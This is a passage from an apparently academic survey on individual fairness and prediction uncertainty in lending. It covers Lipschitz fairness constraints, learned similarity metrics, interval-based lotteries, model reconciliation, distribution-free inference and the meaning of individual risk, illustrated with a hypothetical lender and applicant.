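Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling such errors irreducible without saying which features the claim assumes. They point out that researchers cannot know what they will be able to record in future. They divide the removable error into parts caused by the model, by poor measurement of the features and by poor measurement of the outcome. Only the error that would remain with perfect measurement and a perfect model is truly random, and nobody can tell how large it is.

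Much of this dispute is about words. Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error for a fixed set of features and a fixed outcome, and say that changing the task can reduce it. The real disagreement is that they predict forecasts of people's lives from surveys will usually be poor, while Yan and Rahal think the evidence supports conclusions only about present data and technology. The interviews fit both views. A more detailed questionnaire could have recorded Lola's neighbour, but it is hard to see what in a nine-year-old's file could reveal a father's unexpected death years later.

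Yan and Rahal's point about outcomes also applies to Charles. His grade of 1.75 came from one bad term. If the study had averaged his grades over several years, the prediction of 3.15 might have been much closer, with no change to the features or the model. A lender also chooses how to measure the outcome when it decides whether one payment 90 days late counts as a default.

The objection matters to applicants because a lender could otherwise present a refusal as the best anyone could do. The lender of the 100 thin files can truthfully say that no model of those files would do better, but not that the savers' risk is unknowable, since a bank statement would show it. Asking for bank statements, however, means applicants give up some privacy, and those without savings may fare worse. A new feature also may not help, as the payday-loan records showed. Blattner and Nelson suggest that bank-account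 data might still narrow the gap, but they did not have it to test.

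## Rules that require similar people to be treated similarly

One way to stop a lender from treating equally good borrowers differently is to record more about each person. Another is to keep the same features but require that the learned function not treat similar people too differently. Researchers have proposed several such rules, which differ mainly in how they determine who is similar.

### A limit on the gap between two people

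Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, assume that somebody has supplied a distance d between any two people. It is 0 for people who should get identical treatment and close to 1 for people who have little in common for the decision at hand. A rule f gives each person a probability of some outcome, such as getting a loan, and for every pair of people it must satisfy

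|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ d(x, x')

This is a Lipschitz condition. The decision-maker may choose whichever qualifying rule best serves its aims, and for a known set of people a computer can find that rule efficiently. At least one rule always qualifies, because treating everyone the same meets the condition for any d.

An ordinary cut-off violates the condition. Suppose two applicants have predicted default probabilities of 0.24 and 0.26, and the distance d between them is 0.02. The predictions satisfy the condition, but a cut-off of 0.25 gives the first applicant a 100% chance of a loan and the second 0%. To comply, the lender would have to lower the chance of approval gradually as predicted risk rises, and use a lottery for applicants whose chance is between 0% and 100%.

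The condition also removes functions from the hypothesis class, which adds approximation error wherever p changes faster than d allows. Suppose two equally common kinds of applicant have true probabilities of 0.10 and 0.40, and the distance d between them is 0.10. The best predictions that satisfy the condition are 0.20 and 0.30, each wrong by 0.10, which adds 0.01 to the Brier score no matter how many records the lender has. If the riskier kind is nine times as common as the safer one, the best predictions are 0.28 and 0.38. The safer applicants, whose true probability is 0.10, are then above a cut-off of 0.25.

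In return, the condition can reduce estimation error. Suppose two kinds of applicant both have a true probability of 0.20, and the lender has 25 past borrowers of each. If it estimates separate rates, the exact probability that it treats the two kinds differently is about 0.34 (the normal approximation gave 0.39). If the distance d between them is 0, it must estimate one rate from all 50 borrowers. The standard error then falls from 0.08 to 0.057, and the lender always treats the two kinds the same, but the probability that it wrongly refuses both is still about 0.19.

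Even a perfectly accurate similarity metric d can do harm if the model class cannot represent the true risks. The additive scorecard can give equal predictions to the three kinds of applicant with a true risk of 0.20 only if it gives no weight to either feature. Every applicant then gets the population average of 0.30, and the lender refuses them all.

Dwork and colleagues point out that the condition barely limits how differently people can be treated when d places them far apart. Suppose d is based on credit scores and most members of a minority have low scores. A company could satisfy the condition while showing everyone with a low score an insulting advertisement, which would drive away most of its minority customers and few others.

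### Who sets the distance

Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose d or a civil rights organisation to propose it, rather than trusting the company to set it. They want d to be public and open to revision. They note that many decisions already rely on a measure of this kind, such as credit scores in lending or combinations of grades and test scores in admissions.

If the regulator set d(x, x') equal to the difference between the two true probabilities, p would satisfy the condition, and the rule would add no approximation error to a class that contained p. But neither the regulator nor the lender knows p. If the regulator instead bases d on a moral judgement, for example that postcodes should not matter, the condition may rule out p, in which case enforcing the judgement adds approximation error.

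A distance measure designed for the task is rarely available. According to *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026), auditors usually compare each person with their nearest neighbours in the data after the model has made its predictions. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) says that most research tries to improve the distance measure but leaves open how close two people must be to count as similar, which makes evaluations inconsistent.

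People can also disagree about d. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) calculates how far scores must move to meet a new standard. If we measure the change by the score that moves most, the smallest possible change is half the largest amount by which any pair's gap exceeds its limit. Suppose four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One community wants to halve the gap between the first two people and the gap between the last two. Another wants to halve only the middle gap. Meeting either demand alone means moving scores by up to 1/12. Meeting both means moving them by up to 1/4, three times as far, because the three limits add up and the first and last people can then be at most 1/2 apart. With n people, meeting every candidate standard at once can require moving scores up to n − 1 times as far as meeting the most demanding one.

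Shah also notes that standards that compare people only within a community would allow a score of 0 for everyone in one community and 1 for everyone in another.

### Learning the distance from judgements

Several researchers have tried to estimate d from people's answers to questions. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) relies on an arbiter who knows the field and has no explicit biases. She shows that the estimates extend to new people only under certain assumptions about how easy the distance is to learn. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) ask experts only whether one person is more similar to a second or to a third. They allow for wrong answers, which are more likely when the two distances are close. Their error in d shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of people in the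 study. In their experiments, a model trained to be fair under the estimated distance was about as fair under the true one.

The guarantee assumes that experts answer a fixed share of all possible questions, so the number they must answer grows much faster than the number of people. With 100 people there are 485,100 possible questions, and 1 per cent of them is nearly 5,000.

Like a learned probability, an estimated d has estimation error, which shrinks as experts answer more questions, and it has approximation error if the true distance does not have the assumed form. Olson and colleagues assume a Mahalanobis distance, which is the square root of a weighted sum of the squares and products of the differences between two people's features. Suppose experts correctly say that an irregular income makes no difference to risk among applicants with no missed payment, and that a missed payment makes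 no difference among applicants with a regular income. A Mahalanobis distance on these two features counts a difference in one feature the same way whatever the value of the other. It must therefore also put applicants with both a missed payment and an irregular income, who are risky, at distance 0 from everyone else. Any rule that satisfies the condition then gives all applicants the same prediction. The only way to avoid this is to add the combination of the two features as a separate feature.

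Different methods can also learn different distances from the same answers. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) collected human judgements of reoffending risk and tried several methods on them. The methods predicted people's ratings about equally well but differed in how well they agreed with new answers about who was more similar to whom. A regulator could therefore choose between distances that predict ratings about equally well but protect different pairs of people.

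### From the sample to the population

A learner can check whether a rule treats similar people similarly only on the people in its sample. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, explain why a rule that satisfies this condition perfectly in the sample may still violate it in the population. If the sample contains nobody from a small group, a rule can discriminate against that group and pass every check.

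They also show that requiring perfect fairness can make accurate learning computationally infeasible. In their construction, one distance pairs each person with a hidden counterpart at distance 0 who has the opposite outcome, so any rule that treats the two alike is wrong half the time. Another distance puts everyone far apart and so constrains nothing. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient method can tell these distances apart. An efficient learner that must never violate the fairness condition can therefore do little better than guessing under either distance, even though a simple, fair and perfectly accurate rule exists under the second.

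Their remedy is to allow a few violations. If we draw two people at random, the probability that

|f(x) − f(x')| > d(x, x') + γ

must be at most α, where γ and α are small numbers chosen in advance. To check this on a sample, they divide the people into separate pairs, so that whether one pair breaks the condition is independent of the others. They prove that, if the sample is large enough, a rule with few violations in the sample will probably have only slightly more in the population. The sample must grow with the complexity of the hypothesis class and with one over the squares of the two margins of error, one for α and one for γ. Halving both margins therefore takes 16 times as many people.

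A sample of 1,000 people can be split into 500 separate pairs. If a single rule was fixed in advance and none of these pairs breaks the condition, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.6 per cent of pairs in the population do. A learner that searches many rules needs more people, because some rules will satisfy the condition in the sample by chance.

Rothblum and Yona say that their condition does not protect single individuals or small groups. With α = 0.01, a rule could mistreat a group that makes up 0.5 per cent of the population (5,000 people in a million) in every comparison and still pass, since just under 1 per cent of random pairs include a member of the group. A condition on random pairs can also restrict very little when people have many features, because few random pairs are then alike. If only one pair in 200 is close enough for d to impose any limit, every rule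 passes at α = 0.01.

The learner's accuracy is measured against the best rule that satisfies the condition, so more data does not remove the approximation error that d causes.

### Comparing a person with their neighbours

Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, argue that limiting how much predictions may differ within every pair of similar people can be too strict, because a few difficult pairs may force large changes to the whole model. They compare each person's prediction with an average of the predictions for similar people that gives more weight to closer people, and they penalize the squared differences during training. The comparison also gives each person a score, so an auditor can see whose treatment looks unusual.

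Zhao and Ng acknowledge that averaging can hide differences. A person with a predicted risk of 0.20 gets a perfect score if they have two equally close neighbours with predictions of 0.05 and 0.35. A person with no neighbours within the chosen threshold also gets a perfect score, because the method compares them only with themselves. Zhao and Ng therefore recommend reporting how many people have neighbours within the threshold. People without any are likely to be those for whom the data provide the least evidence, and so the most exposed to estimation error.

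Like any comparison between similar people, the score also misses an error that they all share.

### Equal chances while the intervals overlap

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, avoid the need for the similarity measure d by comparing people on true quality, which for a lender is the probability of repayment. The lender must never give a worse applicant a higher chance of a loan than a better one, even while it is still learning which is which. It may favour one applicant over another only when it is confident that the first is better.

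Suppose the lender can make only one loan. Its confidence interval for the probability of default is 0.15 to 0.25 for applicant A and 0.22 to 0.32 for applicant B. The intervals overlap between 0.22 and 0.25, so B may be the safer borrower, and the lender must give each applicant an equal chance of getting the loan.

If the true probabilities are the midpoints, 0.20 for A and 0.27 for B, always choosing A gives a default rate of 0.20 and drawing lots gives 0.235, so the rule adds 3.5 defaults per 100 loans. If the true probabilities are 0.15 for A and 0.32 for B, it adds 8.5. But if they are 0.25 for A and 0.22 for B, a lender that went by the midpoints would choose the worse applicant every time, and drawing lots lowers the default rate from 0.25 to 0.235.

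The lottery ends when the intervals no longer overlap. If their midpoints stay the same, each half-width has to fall from 0.05 to below 0.035, which takes about twice as many records.

The intervals also need far more records than usual, because they must all be correct at the same time throughout the learning process. An ordinary 95 per cent interval with a half-width of 0.05 around a rate of 0.20 needs about 250 past borrowers. By the formula of Joseph and colleagues, with a 5 per cent chance of any failure, an interval of the same width needs about 4,500 borrowers of each kind after 10,000 loans. Ordinary intervals would not be safe for this purpose. *Uncertainty in Compound Decisions* (2026) warns that intervals which are reliable for each quantity separately can fail for the many comparisons between them. For example, ten independent 95 per cent intervals are all correct only about 60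 per cent of the time.

The time needed to learn under this rule rises steeply with the number of kinds of applicant, because overlapping intervals form chains. Suppose applicant C's interval is 0.30 to 0.40, which overlaps with B's but not with A's. The lender must give A the same chance as B, and B the same chance as C, so A and C get equal chances even though the lender is confident that A is safer. With k kinds of applicant, an ordinary learning method starts to do well after a number of rounds proportional to k. Joseph and colleagues prove that any method that satisfies their rule may need a number proportional to k³. In their worst case, neighbouring kinds differ by only about 1/k, so the method needs around k² observations of each of the k kinds to tell them apart.

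Lotteries based on intervals are already in use at the Swiss National Science Foundation, which draws lots among some research proposals whose quality it cannot clearly separate. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) compares the foundation's method with others. In simulations based on the foundation's statistical model, a new randomised method selected about as many of the best proposals as strict ranking did. A lottery lowers the quality of the selection only slightly when its candidates are nearly equal. The loss is large in Joseph and colleagues' worst case because the chain connects applicants of very different quality.

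### When the truth lies outside the class

If the lender counts defaults for each kind of applicant, the intervals require no assumption about how risk depends on features. With many features, counting is impractical, and the lender has to estimate a function from some class. The guarantee of Joseph and colleagues then relies on the assumption that the true function belongs to that class.

The additive scorecard can lead a lender to treat equally risky applicants differently. Its predictions centre on 0.10 for applicants with neither feature and 0.30 for applicants with only a missed payment, although both default with probability 0.20. With 25 past borrowers of each kind, typical 95 per cent intervals run from 0 to 0.24 and from 0.16 to 0.44. Because these overlap, the lender gives both applicants equal chances. With 400 of each kind, the intervals run from 0.07 to 0.13 and from 0.27 to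 0.33. Neither contains the true value, and the lender favours the first applicant. The intervals typically separate at about 50 borrowers of each kind, and more records only make the lender more confident in a difference that does not exist.

The lender could widen each interval by the largest approximation error it thinks possible. With an allowance of 0.10, the intervals would overlap no matter how many records it had. But a lender that knew the size of the error would already know a good deal about the true probabilities, and if it guessed too high, it would draw lots between applicants who really differ.

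A larger class makes the assumption more plausible but can make learning under the rule much slower. For linear functions, Joseph and colleagues give a method whose learning time grows moderately with the number of features. For functions that require several conditions to hold at once, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no previous default, the number of rounds needed can double with every added feature, reaching about a million with 20 yes/no features. Without the fairness rule, a simple method can learn such functions with a number of mistakes proportional to the number of features. It does so by rejecting applicants it has not yet learned to recognise as good, which the rule forbids.

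### Spreading mistakes over many decisions

A rule could give everyone the same chance of suffering a mistake, instead of comparing their predictions. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019) say in *Average Individual Fairness* that doing this usefully for each individual also requires strong assumptions, such as that the model class contains the truth.

Suppose 100 applicants have identical features, and 20 of them will default. The lender must refuse each of them with the same probability r. The chance of a mistake is r for the 80 who would repay and 1 − r for the 20 who would default. If everyone must have the same chance of a mistake, r has to be one half, so the lender must toss a coin for each of these applicants, and its decisions about everyone else must also be wrong half the time. The lender can avoid this only if people with identical features always have the same outcome and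 the class contains the function that predicts it, because it can then avoid all mistakes.

Kearns and colleagues get around this by counting the mistakes a system makes about each person over many decisions, such as a New York pupil's applications to many schools or the advertisements shown to an internet user. They treat the people and the decision tasks as random samples, each from its own population. A person's error rate is the share of tasks on which the system makes a mistake about that person. All but a small share β of people must have error rates within α of a common value.

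The method trains one model per task and repeatedly adjusts how much each person counts in training. If the models misjudge one pupil at four schools out of ten and another pupil at none, the first pupil's records get more weight in the next round at every school. The method keeps the weights, so it can also train a model for a task that was not in the original data.

The method does not assume that the model class contains the true probabilities, because its results are compared only with those of the best models in the class that meet the requirement. Approximation error remains, but the method can distribute it more evenly. It also needs a lot of data. Under the paper's bounds, halving α takes roughly 16 times as many tasks and 64 times as many people.

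Kearns and colleagues tried the method on American census data, with 200 neighbourhoods in place of people. The 50 tasks were to predict yes/no facts about each neighbourhood from 20 other facts. As they tightened the limit on the spread of error rates, the average error rose, but by less than when they reduced the spread by mixing the most accurate models with random guesses. On new neighbourhoods and 25 new tasks, both the error and the spread were larger, but stricter limits still gave a smaller spread and a higher error. The sample was too small for their theorems to guarantee anything, so this is evidence only that the method can work better than the theorems guarantee.

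People whose outcomes are hard to predict are a problem for this approach. If someone's features barely help predict any of the outcomes, no model can get their error rate much below one half. The method must then either make more mistakes about everyone else or leave that person in the exempt share β. Applicants with thin credit files might therefore be the ones exempted.

The average also counts all mistakes equally. A person who is wrongly refused a mortgage but sees nine well-chosen advertisements has the same error rate as someone who gets the mortgage and sees one badly chosen advertisement out of nine.

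## Two models that disagree about one person: what the data can settle

Suppose a lender's scorecard gives Alice a default probability of 0.30, and a decision tree trained on the same records gives her 0.20. The lender refuses anyone above 0.25, so she gets the loan only if it uses the tree. Alice would like to know which number is wrong, and whether the cause was too few records or a model of the wrong form. Requiring similar treatment for similar people does not answer these questions.

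The outcome of Alice's own loan is only weak evidence about which model's number is right for her. The tree gives her a 0.80 probability of repaying, and the scorecard gives her 0.70. Suppose someone thinks the two numbers are equally likely to be right. If Alice borrows and repays, the odds move only to 8 to 7 in favour of the tree. If she defaults, they move to 3 to 2 in favour of the scorecard. The models probably disagree about many other people too, and the outcomes of all those people together are much stronger evidence.

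### Using the disagreement to correct the models

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, turn this idea into a procedure.

1. Find everyone whose two predictions differ by more than a chosen margin ε, and divide them into two sets according to which model predicts the higher risk.
2. In each set, compare each model's average prediction with the share of people who had the outcome.
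3. Find the model and set with the largest error, measured as the squared gap times the set's share of the population. Shift that model's predictions for everyone in the set by the gap.
4. Repeat until fewer than a chosen share α of people have predictions that differ by more than ε.

Suppose the scorecard predicts a higher risk than the tree does for 10 per cent of applicants, including Alice. Its average prediction for them is 0.30, the tree's is 0.20, and 21 per cent of them defaulted. The lender lowers the scorecard's prediction for each of them by 0.09, which reduces the scorecard's Brier score by 0.1 × 0.09² = 0.00081. Alice's prediction falls from 0.30 to 0.21, and both models now approve her.

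In any such set, the two averages differ by more than ε, so at least one model's average is wrong by more than ε/2. While the models still disagree about a share α of people, one of the two sets contains at least α/2 of the population. Each round therefore lowers one model's Brier score by at least (α/2)(ε/2)², or αε²/8. The procedure must stop because no model's score can fall below the noise. With ε and α both at 0.05, a model that starts 0.01 above the noise can receive at most 640 corrections.

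The corrected scorecard applies a special rule to one set of people, so it falls outside the class of scorecards. The procedure can therefore remove approximation error as well as estimation error. Roth and colleagues argue that predictive multiplicity persists only because people insist on choosing a model from a fixed hypothesis class. When two equally accurate models differ substantially, modelers can use the differences to build a better model, though it may fall outside that class.

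Alice cannot learn from the correction which error affected her. The scorecard may have overrated her set because the set had few records, or because no scorecard can represent their risk. To find out, the lender would have to refit the scorecard on larger samples and see whether the gap of 0.09 shrinks.

The procedure needs fresh records that neither model saw in training. The number needed does not depend on the models' complexity. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is about 1/α² times the number the lender would need to measure the default rate of a single set of size α. With α = 0.05, that is 400 times as many. If the lender has been using the scorecard to make decisions, it will have no such records for people like Alice, whom it refused.

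Other people may propose more models later. Roth and colleagues show that the lender can test these challenges on a single reserved sample, and that the number it can test grows exponentially with the sample's size. A challenger names a group, and the lender must correct the model if the group is large enough and the average prediction for it is far enough from the observed rate. Alice could bring a challenge, but only about a large group that includes her.

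### Reconciliation on real datasets

In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues ran the procedure 4,517 times on five datasets, including COMPAS and German credit records. The two models in each pair had Brier scores within 0.05 of each other, but their predictions differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5 per cent of people. They used a fifth of each dataset to make the corrections and another fifth to measure the results.

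Every run finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256 rounds. The share of people about whom the models disagreed fell to zero in nearly every run, and the models became more accurate. In another test, Behzad and colleagues replaced one model's predictions for the second-largest racial group with random numbers. After reconciliation with an intact model, the damaged model predicted almost as well for that group as the intact one did.

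Zero disagreement here means that no two predictions for the same person differed by more than 0.2. Alice's predictions of 0.30 and 0.20 differ by 0.10, so the procedure would not count them as a disagreement. She could still get the loan under one model and not under the other. A margin of 0.05 would include her case, but by the theoretical bound it would require about 16 times as many records.

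With more than two models, the result depends on the order in which they are reconciled. On census income data, one order gave a final squared error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146, so a person's final prediction can depend on another arbitrary choice. In Behzad and colleagues' comparison, averaging the models' predictions gave a squared error 0.13 lower than reconciling them one after another. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a less arbitrary order, starting with the pairs of models that disagree most.

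### Agreement on a wrong number

Two models can make the same prediction for every person and both be wrong. The invented lender described earlier has two equally accurate models, one using only missed payments and the other only irregular income. Each predicts 0.40 for people with its feature and 0.20 for everyone else.

The models disagree about people with exactly one of the two features. These people default at a rate of 0.20, whichever feature they have, so the procedure lowers the wrong prediction for each group from 0.40 to 0.20. The models then agree about everyone, and the procedure stops. Both models still predict 0.40 for people with both features, who default at a rate of 0.60. The models never disagreed about these people, so the procedure never compared the prediction of 0.40 with their outcomes.

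Roth and colleagues also give an example in which no data on outcomes could reveal the truth. Every day might have a one-half chance of rain, or God might have chosen half of the days at random before the start of time and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Rainfall records would look the same in either case. Two forecasters who both predict one half would have no reason to change their minds unless someone forecast new days better than they did.

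The procedure also leaves a few people about whom the models still disagree, and Alice may be one of them. Because there are so few, Roth and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a panel of experts or using the prediction that favours the person, much as Singh and Castillo proposed for prisoners. But the remaining disagreements may be concentrated in one small group. For a group with share μ of the population, the two models' average predictions can still differ by up to α/μ + ε. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.07 for a group that is half of the population and 0.25 for one that is 5 per cent.

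### A range for Alice's risk

The lender could give Alice a range for her risk instead of a single number. Ideally, the ranges would contain p(x) for 90 per cent of applicants, whatever the true probabilities are, and would narrow as the lender collects more records. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that no method can do both if no combination of feature values ever repeats. Files that record exact incomes, dates and hundreds of other items come close to meeting this condition.

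Two hypothetical lending markets show why. In the uncertain market, everyone has a default probability of p(x) = 0.20. In the settled market, a fifth of all possible files belong to people who are certain to default and the rest to people who are certain to repay, with no pattern in which files belong to which group. If no file repeats, records from the two markets look the same, so the method must produce the same ranges in both.

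In the settled market, every true probability is 0 or 1, and the ranges may exclude it for at most 10 per cent of people. Defaulters are 20 per cent of the population, so even if all the errors fall on them, the ranges must include 1 for at least half of them. The method cannot distinguish defaulters from other people, so it must include 1 in at least half of all its ranges and 0 in nearly all of them. It must therefore do the same in the uncertain market.

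Barber generalises this argument to markets with hidden probabilities between 0 and 1. If everyone's true probability is 0.20, ranges with a 90 per cent guarantee must have an average width of at least 0.75, however many records the lender has. A range that wide is useless for deciding whether Alice's probability is above or below 0.25.

A lender can get narrower ranges by assuming, for instance, that p changes smoothly with the features or belongs to a certain class of functions. But if the assumption is false, the ranges can narrow around the wrong number, as the additive scorecard's did around 0.30 for people with a true risk of 0.20.

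Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, showed when the ranges can narrow without such assumptions. Suppose there are M equally common combinations of feature values and n records. If M is much larger than n², the average width cannot shrink to zero. If M is much smaller than n², it can, and the smallest possible average width is proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2).

M is compared with n² because n records contain about n²/2 pairs of people, so some pairs will share a combination of features unless M is very large. These pairs help because any difference between the outcomes of two people with the same features must be noise. The method starts with any prediction function, such as a logistic regression fitted to half of the records. It then uses the repeated combinations in the other half to separate the function's error from the noise, and puts a range of the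 same width around every prediction. This can work even if most combinations never appear in the records.

With 10,000 records and ten yes/no features, there are 1,024 combinations, and the formula gives about 0.06, ignoring constants. With twenty features, it gives about 0.32. With thirty, there are over a billion combinations. That is more than the square of the number of records, 100 million, so the ranges cannot narrow. Real lenders may do better because many combinations are very rare.

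Even then, the guarantee covers 90 per cent of applicants on average, and Alice may not be one of them. A guarantee for each combination of features would be more useful to her. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), such guarantees for predicting the outcome itself are straightforward when the features take discrete values that repeat, but impossible when no value repeats.

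### What retrained models leave out

A more common way to measure uncertainty is to train many models and see how much their predictions for Alice vary. It reports the spread between models as the removable part of the uncertainty, and the average noise that the models estimate as the rest. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman argue in *Position* that this method misses systematic errors. They show that an error all the models share is counted as noise, because each model estimates noise from how far outcomes fall from its own predictions.

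The invented lender's additive scorecard shows how this works for yes-or-no outcomes. A model that predicts f implies that the noise is f(1 − f). The best additive predictions for the four kinds of applicant are 0.10, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.50, so the average implied noise is 0.19, compared with a true average of 0.18. The table shows what the lender would conclude from retraining the scorecard on many samples, each with 400 past borrowers of each kind.

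| | True value | Estimate from the retrained scorecards |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Estimation error | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Approximation error | 0.01 | none |

The approximation error of 0.01 appears as extra noise in these estimates. With the same features, a model with an interaction term would approve half of the population that the scorecard wrongly refuses. A lender that trusted the estimates would tell refused applicants, incorrectly, that no model could do better with those features.

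Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated the same effect with neural networks. They generated artificial data in which the outcome swings sharply at low values of a single feature, with almost no noise, and follows a smooth but noisy curve at high values. They trained several networks on the same data from different random starting points. At low values, the networks all missed the swings in much the same way, so their predictions differed little, and the networks estimated substantial noise where there was almost none. Strictly, this error was estimation bias, because networks can represent such swings but regularisation prevented these networks from learning them. Approximation error distorts the estimates in the same way.

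Comparing networks trained on the same data also misses part of the estimation error, because the sample never changes. Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on 20 fresh samples, using ten starting points for each, and found more spread among them than among ten networks trained on the same data. The other methods they tried, including retraining on resampled versions of one dataset, also understated the spread. They recommend treating these estimates as lower limits and checking for systematic error separately with held-out records or expert knowledge.

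### Predictions that no chosen test can refute

Nobody can check Alice's prediction against her true probability, so *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proposes a standard that does not require it. The standard compares people's real outcomes with artificial ones, drawn at random using each person's predicted probability. A test takes a person's features and either their real or artificial outcome, and outputs yes or no. The predictions meet the standard if, for every test on a chosen list, the share of yes outputs is nearly the same for real and artificial outcomes.

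For example, a test might check whether a person has a missed payment and a regular income and defaulted. Among the invented lender's applicants, this is true of 0.25 × 0.20 = 5 per cent. If outcomes are drawn from the additive scorecard's prediction of 0.30 instead, it is true of 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5 per cent. The difference is 2.5 percentage points, so the test refutes the scorecard if the tolerance is 1 point but not if it is 3. A test that ignores income would not refute it, because the scorecard's average prediction for people with a missed payment is correct.

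Dwork and colleagues define four versions of the standard, which differ in how much an auditor can see. In their example, a medical board checks a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. The board may see only a sample of patients and their outcomes, or also the program's predictions for them. It may also be able to query the program about any patient, or even read its code. When the board sees predictions only for the sampled patients, the standard is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. If it can query the program or read its code, it can refute more predictors, but a predictor that passes may have to be far more complex. Dwork and colleagues take this difference as a scientific reason to let auditors query a risk tool instead of giving them only its past predictions.

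Predictions can meet this standard without being the true probabilities. If half of a population is certain to default and half is certain to repay, and no feasible test can tell the two groups apart, a prediction of one half for everyone meets the standard. Alice could learn that no test on the list refutes the lender's predictions, but a test that someone adds later might refute them.

The number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, so a million tests need about twice as many records as a thousand. Halving the tolerance, however, takes roughly 16 times as many records. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) show in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* that the number of records needed also depends on what the lender already knows about p.

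Suppose the lender knows that applicants with a guarantor always repay, and knows nothing about anyone else. It needs no records to pass tests that concern only applicants with a guarantor, because predicting a default probability of 0 for them passes every such test. If the list also includes every possible test of the other applicants, passing it is as hard as learning p for those applicants. If the lender is not sure that applicants with a guarantor always repay, it needs records to pass the tests that concern them too.

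Hu and colleagues prove that a learner can need many more records when the truth may lie outside a known class of functions than when it lies inside. When it may lie outside, the learner aims only to do nearly as well on the tests as the best function in the class. Ordinary yes-or-no classification has no comparable gap, because the same measure of a class's complexity determines how many records are needed in both cases.

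### Whether Alice has a probability of her own

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) questions whether there is a true number that the lender could get wrong. Suppose we want to know the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. We can take people who match Sam in age, sex and smoking and count how many die, but matching on diet or exercise as well would give a different number. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The rate might approach a fixed value as we match on more facts, but Dawid sees little evidence that it does. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because eventually no one else matches Sam on every fact.

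The same difficulty affects p(x). If nobody else has Alice's exact file, the share of people with her features who default is either 0 or 1. To get a number such as 0.21, we have to describe her less exactly or imagine a larger population containing other people with the same file. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) objects to the second option, arguing that assuming true probabilities exist is problematic even for a fixed set of features.

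Dawid also tries starting from individual forecasts and judging them by outcomes, without assuming that true probabilities exist. A weather forecaster's average prediction should match the observed frequency of rain on any set of days chosen using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays after two wet days. If two forecasters with the same information both pass every such check, their forecasts must converge in the long run. This nearly defines a single correct probability, but that probability depends on the information used and usually cannot be computed. Dawid concludes that individual risk remains "highly problematic" as a concept, though useful in practice.

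*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) takes the opposite view, that each person has a risk, possibly unobservable, and that a group's risk is the average of its members' risks. On this view, the default rate of 0.21 in Alice's set estimates the average of real individual risks, including hers.

Roth and colleagues think the procedure works whichever view is right. Even if every true probability were 0 or 1, two people who accept the same data would still have to bring their models into agreement. Critics say that a file leaves out what makes a person unique. Roth and colleagues reply that the lender can add that information to the file, because the number of records the procedure needs does not grow with the number of features. The procedure makes the models agree, but it does not settle what the agreed number means for Alice. *Does calibration mean what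 they say it means* (2024) points out that a person belongs to many groups with different rates, so someone still has to decide which rate is right for that person.

Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that no single rate is right. In this account, every probability comes from a method that turns selected facts about a situation into a number. These numbers are useful if they add up to the number of events that occur in the sets of cases that matter to the user. A lender with many loans of equal value, for example, can then work out its total gain in advance. Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because people can choose a method they expect to be accurate on the sets they care about.

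This answer suits a lender better than an applicant. Of the 100 applicants with thin credit files in an earlier example, 29 default. The lender gets the right total by predicting 0.29 for everyone, and also by predicting 0.05 for the sixty savers and 0.65 for the other forty. If Alice is a saver, she cares about the default rate among savers, and the lender's correct total does not help her get a loan. She can object to the refusal without relying on a true probability of her own, by arguing that people with savings like hers rarely default. The lender can check this against repayment records if it starts to record savings.
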